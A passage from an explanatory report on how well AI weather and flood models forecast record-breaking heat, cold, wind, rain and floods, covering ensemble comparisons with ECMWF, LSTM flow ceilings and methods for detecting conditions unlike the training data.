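A probabilistic model needs no such correction, because its ensemble already provides a distribution. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts of heat over land in 2022 made up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 11 to 21 percent for GenCast and 9 to 17 percent for FGN. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for records was 24 percent better than ECMWF's, and GenCast's was 21 percent better.

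Twelve hours before the July 2022 heatwave peaked in London, all 50 members of ECMWF's ensemble still forecast a lower temperature than the city reached. GenCast gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the one reached.

Much of the ECMWF ensemble's problem was overconfidence, which simple statistics can reduce. Wessel and colleagues used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to correct the ensemble's bias and spread, and the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast fell to between 9 and 16 percent, about the same as for the AI models. Weather services routinely apply such corrections, so the corrected ensemble is the fairer comparison. It still scored worse than both AI ensembles on the Brier score, partly because it now predicted too many records, while FGN's probabilities added up to almost exactly the number that occurred.

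Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including FGN, on heat, cold and wind two to ten days ahead, using a much coarser grid. Positive numbers in the table mean the AI ensembles had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble, with the threshold set at the old record.

| Records | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18 to 34 percent better | 2 to 10 percent better |
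| Cold | 34 to 41 percent better | 9 to 17 percent better |
| Wind | three models 16 to 19 percent better, one 29 percent worse | the same three still better, the fourth still worse |

GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast with a coarser grid, did badly on wind. Some of the other models also lost their advantage when wind went far beyond the old record. When it exceeded the record by two standard deviations of the yearly maxima (a record depth of 2), FGN and another model, U-Cast, scored about 5 percent worse than ECMWF's ensemble in forecasts made ten days ahead.

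For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew with depth. Two days ahead and at a depth of 2, they scored 55 to 62 percent better than ECMWF's ensemble. This is limited evidence that they can extrapolate, because only 28 of nearly five million cases passed the threshold, and several of those may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from the other cases, where the AI ensembles gave fewer false alarms. ECMWF's ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases that passed the threshold, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than ECMWF's.

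Avoiding false alarms is a real skill that matters to emergency managers, but it is different from predicting a heatwave far beyond the record, and an overall score combines the two. Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99 percent of FGN's improvement for heat came from cases where no record was broken. The other three models also improved in cases where a record was broken.

The results for extreme cold are more convincing. In the 203 cases at a depth of 2, all four AI ensembles made better two-day forecasts than ECMWF, and FGN's average penalty was about half of ECMWF's.

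### Which dataset counts as the truth?

The two October studies found opposite errors in ECMWF's ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many at great depth. The difference in depth may explain part of this, but the studies also checked the forecasts against different datasets.

Thermometers do not cover every grid cell, so researchers check forecasts against either ERA5 or the operational analysis that ECMWF uses to start its own forecasts. ERA5 has a coarser grid and smooths out mountains. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

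Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how much this matters for the deterministic models in the April study. They took the cases that were records in ERA5 in 2020, kept the two-day forecasts the same, and changed only the dataset against which they measured the error (RMSE):

| Records in ERA5 | HRES against ERA5 | GraphCast against ERA5 | HRES against operational analysis | GraphCast against operational analysis |
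|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Cold | 2.51 °C | 2.00 °C | 1.25 °C | 1.69 °C |
| Wind | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat and cold, each model does better than the other when both are scored against the dataset closest to its own origins. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored each model against its own dataset, which is common practice. In this table, that would mean comparing 0.87 °C for HRES with 1.42 °C for GraphCast. This method also gave HRES a slightly easier target, because heat and cold records picked from ERA5 tend to be a little less extreme in the operational analysis.

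HRES still outperforms the AI models on wind with either dataset, so wind is the most robust part of the April result. But this advantage also depends on choosing cases by their outcome. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead chose cases in which both HRES and an AI model had forecast a wind record, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, and the results against the operational analysis were mixed.

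The findings on AI ensembles also depend on the data used to check the forecasts. GenCast and FGN lost most of their advantage when Wessel and colleagues checked them against ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble had better Brier scores for records in forecasts valid at midnight UTC. Against records at 5,778 weather stations, FGN's Brier score was 10 percent better than ECMWF's at 72 hours and 19 percent better at 84 hours. Stations measure local peaks that a grid cell averages out, and about half of the station records were still hotter than every member of either AI ensemble, compared with 62 to 63 percent for ECMWF's ensemble.

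### What a simple record alarm would have caught

These comparisons also show how the simplest novelty signal would perform. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever a deterministic forecast passes the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues report how often such forecasts were right in 2020, two days ahead and with ERA5 as the truth:

| Forecast | Heat records caught | Heat alarms that were right | Wind records caught | Wind alarms that were right |
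|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 34 percent | 74 percent | 22 percent | 62 percent |
| HRES | 25 percent | 35 percent | 43 percent | 25 percent |

Measured against the operational analysis, HRES predicts 68 percent of heat records and GraphCast 40 percent. An alarm based on GraphCast would be fairly trustworthy when it went off, but the lack of an alarm would be weak evidence that no record was coming, because GraphCast misses most of them.

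At longer range, averaging can remove almost all warnings of records. Ten days ahead, FuXi forecast only 19 cold records and 38 wind records in all of 2020, while ERA5 contains 1,084 and 2,676. With an ensemble, a weather service can issue a warning when the probability of a record reaches a chosen level, such as 10 percent, even if the average forecast falls well short of one.

### Tropical cyclones

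In Chalumeau and colleagues' tests on 2025 storms, FGN usually predicted a storm's location better than ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast did so for 78 percent of the storms. Both AI models' improvement over ECMWF in overall scores was also larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, which is evidence that their skill is not limited to ordinary weather.

The AI models' peak winds were too weak for roughly the first week of the forecast, and the spread of their ensembles was not well calibrated. ECMWF's ensemble had an average peak wind bias below 10 percent. The test covered only storms that went on to reach hurricane strength, so it does not measure how often the AI models forecast hurricanes that never form. Most of these storms also did not break records.

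### Combining the two kinds of model

In November 2026 Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compare AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. They concluded that AI models mostly do better on temperature extremes within the range of past data, on cyclone tracks and on the location of weather systems, while physics-based models still do better on the size of very intense events and on records. But only a handful of the papers dealt with records, and the largest of those was the disputed April study. The review excluded preprints, so it did not cover either October study.

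In one case from the review, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States in December 2022 and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models failed to reproduce the extreme temperature contrast. The researchers who studied the case suspect that the AI models had simply learned the typical speed of such fronts. If so, they got the timing right for a reason that would not hold in the next unusual storm.

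Weather services can also combine the two kinds of model, and Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent improvements in these hybrids. Most commonly, a machine-learning model corrects a physics-based model's output, such as its rainfall totals. In another type, which Canada uses operationally, an AI model supplies the large-scale weather pattern and a physics-based model computes the storms within it.

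Combining the two kinds of model in this way would have suited the Henan storm, where GraphCast placed the rain better and ECMWF's model came closer to the total. It worked well for the floods in North China in July 2023. Messori and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2024), who ran a regional physics-based model using Pangu-Weather's forecast for the conditions at its edges. Up to 8.5 days ahead, this gave useful forecasts of where more than 400 millimetres of rain would fall. With a physics-based global forecast at the edges, the forecasts were useful only up to three days ahead.

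Corrections learned from past errors are less reliable when a record is broken. They rely on the physics-based model being wrong in the same way as before, and a new kind of storm may produce a new kind of error. Messori and colleagues warn that the skill of hybrid systems can also degrade in extreme or atypical conditions. Using AI for the large-scale pattern carries less of this risk, because the physics-based model still computes the rain and wind.

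### What the evidence supports, and the gap on rain

The answer depends on the variable and on whether the AI model forecasts one outcome or many:

| Extreme | One AI forecast against HRES | AI ensemble against ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Record heat | Forecasts are too mild; the ranking depends on the reference dataset | AI usually better, with few cases far beyond the record |
| Record cold | Forecasts are too mild; the ranking depends on the reference dataset | AI mostly better, including on the records themselves |
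| Record wind | HRES better on records that occurred | Mixed, and weaker far beyond the record |
| Tropical cyclones | AI usually better on track, worse on strength | AI better on track, with peak winds too weak |
| Record rain | GraphCast better in one study, after a correction made in hindsight | No systematic test in these studies |

AI forecasts therefore no longer generally do worse on record heat, at least when the AI model is an ensemble. The evidence is still limited, because both October studies cover only 2022 and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. These were also local records, which a model may predict by translocation, so success on them doesn't show that it could forecast an event beyond the range of its global training data.

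Rain is the largest gap in the evidence. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases and depends heavily on resolution. Of the two October studies, one tested only temperature and the other only temperature and wind. Biegert and colleagues included 24-hour rain, but they used a grid with cells about 165 kilometres wide at the equator and scored forecasts against ERA5. ERA5 badly underestimated the rain at the centre of the Henan storm, so a model could have scored well that day while missing much of the rain that flooded Zhengzhou.

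Smaller studies of heavy rain have mixed results. Messori and colleagues report that over Bangladesh, GraphCast had the smallest average error for rain one to three days ahead but gave more false alarms for extreme rain than two physics-based models. In China, the best model for extreme rain depended on the score used. When researchers refined FuXi's rainfall forecasts to a 1-kilometre grid there, the refined forecasts beat those from HRES, but both still underestimated the most intense rain. None of the studies systematically compares AI and physics-based models on record hourly rain over a city, the kind of rain Zhengzhou's leaders needed to know about.

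## Do flood models trained on past floods predict larger ones?

Turning a forecast of record rain into a flood warning requires a second model to estimate how much water the rain will add to a river. That model has its own training record, usually a few decades of river gauge measurements, and it can fail even when the rain forecast is right.

### From rain to river flow

A catchment is the land that drains to a given point on a river. Hydrologists often express the flow at that point as a depth, as if the water were spread evenly over the catchment, so that it has the same unit as rainfall. In a catchment of 100 square kilometres, a flow of 73 millimetres a day is about 84 cubic metres per second.

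Conceptual models treat a catchment as a few connected stores of snow, soil water and groundwater, with rules for how fast each one drains. The most common neural network for predicting river flow, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has no such stores. It learns from gauge records what flow tends to follow from its inputs, which are typically a year of daily weather and fixed facts about the catchment, such as its terrain, soil and geology.

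The network's memory is a list of numbers called cell states. Each day it updates every cell state c and computes a hidden value h from it:

c(t) = f · c(t − 1) + i · g

h(t) = o · tanh(c(t))

The term g depends on the day's weather and the previous day's hidden values, and lies between −1 and 1. The gates f, i and o, which lie between 0 and 1, control how much old memory remains, how much new information enters and how much of the memory reaches the output. The cell states after weeks of rain differ from those after a drought, so the model can predict different flows for the same storm.

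An error in forecast rain often leads to a larger percentage error in forecast runoff into rivers. Suppose the ground can absorb 60 millimetres of rain, and 150 fall when 100 were forecast. The rain forecast was a third too low, but 90 millimetres run off instead of 40, so the runoff forecast was 56 percent too low. If the ground were already saturated, both forecasts would be a third too low.

### Rain forecasts for floods in Luxembourg

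Rehman and Teferle (2026), in *Physics vs. AI in Weather Prediction*, compared rain forecasts for three floods in and around Luxembourg, in 2016, 2018 and July 2021. They tested GraphCast, FuXi and ECMWF's AIFS against WRF, a regional physics-based model with a 12-kilometre grid, which they corrected with local observations every six hours. They scored the forecasts over about a month around each flood, counting a six-hour period as wet if at least 1 millimetre fell.

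| Model | Wet periods caught | Wet forecasts that were wrong | Average error in the 2021 period, per six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRF | 55 percent | 52 percent | −1.6 mm |
| GraphCast | 61 percent | 54 percent | −1.8 mm |
| AIFS | 77 percent | 58 percent | −1.2 mm |
| FuXi | 47 percent | 70 percent | −2.1 mm |

AIFS was best at detecting rain and underestimated rainfall totals the least in 2021. But at the peak of the July 2021 flood, only WRF reproduced the narrow, intense band of rain that radar showed from Belgium to western Germany. GraphCast put the rain in the right area but smoothed it and made the peaks too weak, AIFS spread it too broadly, and FuXi produced almost none.

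AIFS's smaller average error might make it more useful for large rivers, which collect rain from a wide area. WRF might be more useful for steep valleys, where the local rainfall peak matters more, because it came closer to that peak. Rehman and Teferle did not run a river model, so this remains a guess. The test was also easier than real forecasting, because every AI forecast covered only six hours and started from ERA5. ECMWF had fine-tuned AIFS on years that included all three floods. GraphCast had not trained on 2021 and did no worse that year, but detecting 1 millimetre of rain is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extremes.

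### Why the forecast has a ceiling

Now suppose the rain forecast is perfect. In many LSTMs the predicted flow Q is a weighted sum of the hidden values, which is called a linear output layer:

Q = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Training fixes the bias b and the weights w. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, and the gate o can only shrink it, so every hidden value lies between −1 and 1 too. The largest possible sum has every positive weight multiplied by almost 1 and every negative weight by almost −1. Therefore

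Q < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

The forecast cannot exceed this value, however much rain goes in. For example, a hypothetical network with a bias of 1 and weights of 4, −3 and 2 has a ceiling of 10. If the third hidden value never rises above 0.2 in practice, the highest forecast is 8.4. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the ceiling before a storm arrives. A different output layer would change the formula, but the hidden values would still be bounded.

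The ceiling on a network's predictions depends heavily on the training data, because training increases the weights only as much as it takes to fit the recorded flows. In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) trained one network on 531 US catchments together and a separate network on each. In the test years, 10 daily flows exceeded the joint network's ceiling, while more than 6,300 exceeded the ceiling of the network trained only on their own catchment.

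Including floods from wet catchments in the training data raises the highest flow an LSTM can predict for dry ones, and storms there give the network examples of heavier rain than a dry catchment has recorded. This is translocation applied to rivers. Yet in 122 of 150 studies that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed, researchers had trained on single catchments. A local agency that trains an LSTM only on its own river is likely to get a model with a low limit on the flows it can predict, and not notice because ordinary flows rarely come near that limit.

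Many catchments do not guarantee a high enough ceiling, however. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments and then fed them extreme rainfall. The standard network's ceiling was well below the largest flood in its own training data:

| Network | Theoretical ceiling | Highest flow in the rainfall tests | Largest flow in training |
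|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hidden values, Swiss data | 73 mm/day | 60 mm/day | 183 mm/day |
| 256 hidden values, Swiss data | 120 mm/day | 75 mm/day | 183 mm/day |
| 256 hidden values, Swiss and US data | 194 mm/day | 110 mm/day | 299 mm/day |

Only 66 days in the Swiss training data, about 0.01 percent, had flows above 73 millimetres. Training minimises the squared error over all days, so a network may score better by fitting ordinary flows well and missing the extreme ones.

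The practical limit is lower still because the hidden values never all reach their extremes together. Even 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days did not push the standard network's prediction above 60 millimetres a day. Baste and colleagues found that in one-day storms, the input gate often kept most of the extreme rain out of the memory, or the forget gate discarded what the memory already held. Penalising the largest errors more during training raised the theoretical limit to about 101 millimetres a day, but it did not raise the practical limit, and overall accuracy fell.

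The ceiling rarely matters for most rivers, because their flows per square kilometre are far below it. Baste and colleagues saw the clearest flattening in catchments where much of the rain becomes runoff. A cloudburst there can cause a flood within hours.

### Training without the large floods

The best-known test of extrapolation withheld large floods from training, much as Sun and colleagues withheld strong cyclones. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues trained an LSTM on 498 US catchments, using only years whose peak flow had a return period of five years or less, and tested it on years with larger peaks. They calibrated the conceptual Sacramento model on the same training years.

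The Sacramento model's errors grew faster than the LSTM's as floods became rarer, and the LSTM did better in every category. The LSTM also did better than the physics-based US National Water Model, except on floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, where the National Water Model was slightly better. The National Water Model had an advantage because its calibration had not excluded large floods. All the models underestimated the highest flows, typically by 17 percent for the LSTM, 20 percent for the National Water Model and 31 percent for the Sacramento model.

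Frame and colleagues also tested an LSTM constrained to account for all the water it receives. They expected this to help, since an ordinary LSTM can lose excess rain, but the constrained network did worse than the ordinary one on the withheld floods.

These results favoured LSTMs but do not show that the networks can predict floods beyond their whole training record. Frame and colleagues withheld floods according to their rarity in each catchment. A hundred-year flood in a dry catchment may be smaller, in millimetres, than one that occurs every few years in a wet catchment, and the wet catchment's floods stayed in the training data. The LSTM could therefore have succeeded by translocation, applying what it learned in wet catchments to dry ones. Baste and colleagues report that when Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the test, a hybrid of an LSTM and a conceptual model was slightly better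 than the LSTM on the most extreme floods.

When a model has less training data, its success can depend on a few months of records. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) tested a neural river model for a stretch of the Mississippi near Vicksburg on the historic flood of 2011. A version trained on all the data from 2002 and 2008 handled the flood, but one trained on only part of those data, with the rest held back for the usual quality checks, failed catastrophically.

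### Rain beyond the record

Baste and colleagues kept all the floods in the training data, because withholding them makes a model worse than the one a service would use. They replaced the rain on 201 very wet days in 25 catchments with the amounts Swiss engineers design for at return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years. They compared the LSTM with a hybrid model in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conceptual model. The conceptual part conserves water, and its outflow keeps rising with the amount stored.

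On ordinary data the LSTM was slightly better. Its median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the hybrid. (This common score is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow.) When the storms became more extreme, the order reversed:

| Going from the 50-year to the 300-year storm | Rain | LSTM flow | Hybrid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
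| Strongest one-day response in each of the 25 catchments | +43 percent | +25 percent | +48 percent |
| The three strongest responses of all | +39 percent | +6 percent | +51 percent |

Hydrologists usually expect the share of rain that runs off to stay the same or rise as a storm grows, because more of the ground becomes saturated. In the LSTM, that share fell, with forecast flow rising by 6 percent when the rain rose by 39 percent. The true flows are unknown because the storms were synthetic and only the rain was changed, not the temperature or sunshine that would go with it, but such a small increase is hard to defend.

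This flattening also hides uncertainty. Near the limit, an ensemble of rain forecasts ranging from a 50-year to a 300-year storm would produce nearly identical river forecasts.

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li et al., November 2026) reported a similar failure in a network from the family of models behind Google's global flood forecasts. The test ran the network, with its publicly released weights, on storms up to ten times the largest in a synthetic record. The network predicted that only 35 of 526 millimetres of added rain, or 7 percent, would run off, although the soil in the test could hold just 320 millimetres. A simple bucket model that conserves water predicted that 56 to 100 percent would. The network was given partly invented inputs and set up to represent an average catchment, so the result does not measure Google's full system, but it is a good reason for Google to run the same test on that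 system.

Physical structure does not guarantee that a model will be physically consistent or accurate beyond its record. Physics-based and conceptual models passed 76 percent of all the physical consistency tests in *HydroTuring*, and AI-based models passed 74 percent. Li and colleagues also cite Frame's test as evidence that LSTMs degrade more than well-calibrated models beyond their record, although the Sacramento model's errors in that test grew faster than the LSTM's.

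### Floods that rise within hours

Daily averages can hide the peak of a flash flood, and LSTMs look weaker on hourly data. In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid model that covers more than 800,000 stretches of river. For floods with return periods above 100 years, the hybrid's error in peak size was about 39 percent, compared with 59 percent for an hourly LSTM. Its error in the timing of the peak was 3 hours, compared with 5.5 for the LSTM.

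Part of that gap may come from the rain data, because the two models used different sources. Their overall accuracy was almost the same. A second comparison used the same source of rain data for all the models and counted the floods above the 50-year level whose peak each model predicted to within 20 percent in size and three hours in timing. The hybrid predicted 33 percent more of these floods that accurately than the National Water Model did, and 159 percent more than an operational LSTM system. This means the National Water Model predicted nearly twice as many as the LSTM system, the reverse of what Frame and colleagues' daily test would suggest. That LSTM system was also weak on ordinary flows, so the result does not show that LSTMs in general are poor at predicting large floods.

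The experiments support using an LSTM trained on many catchments to predict floods that are rare locally but no larger than floods elsewhere in its training data. For a flood near or above the LSTM's practical limit, a hybrid or conceptual model is the safer choice, even if it scores slightly worse over the year.

### What river models leave out

Some floods depend little on the flow at a gauge. In cities, the depth of water in a street depends on the slope of the road and the state of the drains, and a rainfall-runoff network has no input for a blocked culvert. E&E News' *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding* explains that flash floods are also so brief that data on them are scarce. Google therefore used AI to extract past flash floods from news reports, though the resulting record will be least complete where few journalists work.

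Dams and embankments can fail, and people operate reservoirs according to rules and judgement. Yang and colleagues' hybrid model does not represent reservoir operations. No model trained on earlier flows at Wangzongdian in Henan could have learned what would happen when the road embankment there burst.

Many streams also have no gauge. The flood in the Texas Hill Country in July 2025 began in small, steep catchments on an unmonitored branch of the Guadalupe River. A model that has learned from similar catchments can forecast floods there, but nobody can check the forecasts without measurements. Yang and colleagues say they have not yet validated their forecasts for ungauged rivers.

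### What users see above the top threshold

Google's Flood Hub is a public map of AI flood forecasts up to seven days ahead. According to Bellingcat's *Google Flood Hub*, in June 2025 the map covered over 1,800 sites, home to 460 million people, in more than 80 countries. Each site is a coloured pin, and users can compare the forecast with the site's danger levels.

Once a forecast passes the highest level, the pin's colour can't change any further, just as Zhengzhou's alerts could go no higher than red. The predicted water level can still rise, but if the network's output flattens near its limit, the curve that the user sees will flatten too. Google's *Flood Hub* help centre has entries on the models, the data sources and "significant flood events", but none specifically on forecasts beyond the range of the training data.

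*Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) describes a research system for floods from combined rain and high water. The system adds rain or surge to a forecast to see how the flood would change, and it labels results that go beyond its training data rather than discarding them. In a simulated test, six-hour rainfall in the training data never exceeded 149 millimetres, and a quarter of the test storms passed that amount with the largest addition. For Miami-Dade County in Florida, however, the researchers limited only the added amount, not the total, to the range in the training data. An ordinary addition to an already extreme forecast can therefore take the total beyond anything in the record.

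## Can a system detect that conditions are unlike its training data?

An alarm that compares each value with the largest in the training data misses days when ordinary values occur in an unusual combination. Some detection methods compare the input with the training data, and others check the forecasts for warning signs, but both kinds have known failures.

### Distance from the training data

Suppose a flood model for a small valley uses soil moisture and river level, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The two have a correlation of 0.9, because wet soil and high water usually occur together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this correlation into account. For values a and b with correlation ρ, it is

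D = √[(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)]

If both values are +2, the distance is √(0.8/0.19), or about 2. If the river is at +2 and the soil at −2, the distance is √(15.2/0.19), or about 9. Neither day sets a record for the river or the soil, since a normally distributed variable exceeds +2 about one day in 44. But if the data follow a normal distribution, 12 percent of days are at least as far out as the first day, and almost none are as far out as the second. The second day's combination of a high river and dry soil, perhaps after a dam release, is new to the model.

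With more variables, the formula becomes D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x is the vector of the day's values, and μ and Σ are the variables' averages and covariances in the training data. This treats the data as one oval cloud. If winter and summer days form separate clusters, a day midway between them gets a small distance, even though no past day resembled it.

Measuring the distance to the nearest past case, or analogue, avoids this problem. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed such a method for models that predict conditions across a map. They scale and weight the input variables, find the distance d from the new point to the closest training point, and divide it by the average distance d̄ between training points:

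DI = d / d̄

A dissimilarity index (DI) of zero means that the new point is identical to a training point. In one illustration, the new point is 2.46 from the closest training point and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29, or 1.07. *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for the method, gives the usual threshold as the 75th percentile of the training data's own index values plus 1.5 times their interquartile range. If the middle half of those values runs from 0.2 to 0.4, the threshold is 0.7, and a new point with an index of 1.07 lies outside the model's "area of applicability".

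Meyer and Pebesma calculate the training data's own values by measuring the distance from each point to the nearest one in a different cross-validation group, a block of data that developers hold back together. For weather, each block should contain whole storms or seasons, because weather is very similar from one hour to the next. Otherwise the training distances would be tiny, and the system would flag almost every new day as unlike its training data.

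The index also gives one isolated training point as much weight as a dense cluster, as *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) points out. If the training data contained a single storm like Henan's in August 1975, a second such storm could get an index near zero even though the model had learned from only one example. The CAST software therefore also counts how many training points lie within the threshold distance.

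### Every weather map is new in some detail

Every day's weather is unprecedented if described in enough detail. Suppose a weather map had 100 independent features, and a random past day had a 50% chance of matching today on each. Only about one day in 10³⁰ would match on all of them. With ten features, about one day in 1,000 would match, so forty years of daily maps would contain about 14 matches.

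*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting from past data would require about 10³⁰ years of it, yet AI weather models forecast well after training on about forty. The paper attributes this to coarse training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn how those motions affect large-scale weather but do not reproduce the rapid error growth that the motions cause.

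A detector also has to simplify, so someone must choose which variables, region and scale to use. Including everything can hide an anomaly. With 100 independent variables, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100 and exceeds 124 on one ordinary day in 20. A day with one variable five standard deviations from its mean and the rest at typical values also scores about 124, so an alarm based on all 100 variables would not flag it as unusual. For the Dubai storm of April 2024, the informative quantity was the northward flow of moisture over one small area, which a global average would have obscured.

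The best detector also depends on the event, which nobody knows in advance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, showed this with networks that classify images. They scored detectors by the probability that a random unfamiliar image ranks as more unusual than a random familiar one, so chance is 50%. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions in the data raised the score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images made other sets harder to detect, and the researchers could find the best directions only because they already had the unfamiliar images.

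Many detectors measure distance between a network's internal features instead of between its raw inputs. These features may omit information that the network's task did not require. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The detection score was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs. A weather network trained without strong cyclones might likewise represent a Category 5 storm in almost the same way as a Category 2 storm.

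### Estimated density

A density model estimates how closely the training data cluster around each possible state, and the alarm goes off where the density is low. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it can represent several clusters. Neural networks can estimate densities for whole images or weather maps, but *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) summarises evidence that these networks can give unfamiliar images a higher density than their training images. One explanation is that the networks rely on simple background statistics that both sets of images share.

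Better networks would not fully solve this. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a perfect density changes with the way the data are expressed. Suppose rainfall on wet days follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 millimetres:

p(x) = (1/10) e^(−x/10)

The density at 0.1 millimetres of rain, a drizzle, is about 147 times the density at 50 millimetres, a downpour, so an alarm that flags low density flags the downpour first. If the modeller uses the logarithm of rainfall instead, the density becomes x · p(x), where p(x) is the original density, and the downpour's density is 3.4 times the drizzle's. The alarm then flags the drizzle first, even though the weather and its probabilities have not changed.

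Density can also mislead when there are many variables. If the data are normally distributed, density is highest where every variable equals its average, but almost no real day is close to average in every variable. A forecast that has smoothed away every extreme could therefore get a high density even though it resembles almost no real day.

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, include the forecast in the calculation. They estimate the joint density of the input x and the forecast ŷ:

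log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x)

A generative network learns the joint density of inputs and outcomes from past pairs. Its first term is low when the input is unfamiliar, and its second is low when the forecast outcome rarely follows such an input. The researchers class a case as unfamiliar if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a sample of training cases.

In simulated fluid flows, the probability density of the input alone was a poor guide to forecast error. One group of flows had the highest input densities but large errors. The joint density tracked the errors closely.

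Raonić and colleagues also tested the method on 12-hour humidity forecasts. They trained a forecasting network on South American data from 2016 to 2021 and tested it on 2023 data from four regions. Its forecasts were best in South America, moderately good in Australia and Oceania, and poor in Africa and Asia. The detector classed all the African and Asian cases as unfamiliar, along with most of the Australian ones. Its label matched whether the forecast error was large or small in 96 percent of cases. This is promising, but another continent may be easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a record storm in the training region, and the network used only humidity. The joint density still depends on the choice of variables.

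### Disagreement among trained models

Developers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks should give similar forecasts where examples are plentiful, but their forecasts may differ where there are too few examples to constrain them.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), on forecasts of El Niño, calls disagreement among networks epistemic uncertainty, and the unpredictability that remains within each network's own forecast aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose half the networks give a 5 percent chance of a flood and half give 95 percent. The average is 50 percent, the same as if every network gave 50 percent, so an emergency manager who received only the average could not tell the two cases apart. The paper measures disagreement by adding up the variance of the networks' probabilities for each outcome. This gives 0.405 for the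 first case, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two outcomes, and zero for the second.

Beucler and colleagues explain that members of an AI ensemble can differ in the random input to one network or in the network itself. Only differences between networks represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. Most of the ensemble's spread may therefore have nothing to do with unfamiliar conditions.

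The spread also depends on the model's design. In the physics-based models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined, tiny differences in the starting state grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. AI weather models usually lack this rapid growth. Tiny differences grew slowly in the version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour steps. They grew much faster in the version with one-hour steps, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. A narrow ensemble may therefore reflect the model's time step rather than familiar weather. Larger starting differences grew at similar rates in AI and physics-based models, so the problem mainly affects ensembles that start from very small differences.

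Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, examined uncertainty estimates during the Pakistan floods and the China heatwave of August 2022. They ran FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO from 50 slightly different starting states, which they generated with four methods. They scored each ensemble on how well it separated days above the local 99th percentile from other days, with 1 for perfect separation and 0 for chance.

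One day ahead, GraphCast's best ensembles scored about 0.86 for rain in Pakistan and 0.94 for heat in China. FuXi's rain score fell from 0.83 to 0.32 at longer lead times, and SFNO's stayed below 0.44. The ensembles' spread was slightly too small compared with that of ECMWF's ensembles. Worldwide, the choice of network explained over 60 percent of the variation in this score for most variables, far more than the method of disturbing the starting state. Running several different networks would therefore probably reveal more uncertainty than adding members to a single network's ensemble.

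Some evidence suggests that AI models disagree more in unfamiliar conditions. Landsberg and McAfee (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, found that disagreement among AI climate models increased after a uniform warming. But in the ordinary climate, the AI ensemble varied too little compared with ERA5 and produced more limited extremes than the physics-based ensemble. Networks with the same gap in their training data can also make the same error, as the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones did for Hurricane Lee.

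### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new forecast. In the simplest version, a forecaster collects the model's errors on 99 past cases that were not used in training and sorts them by size. If the 90th smallest error is 3 °C, the range extends 3 °C above and below the next forecast.

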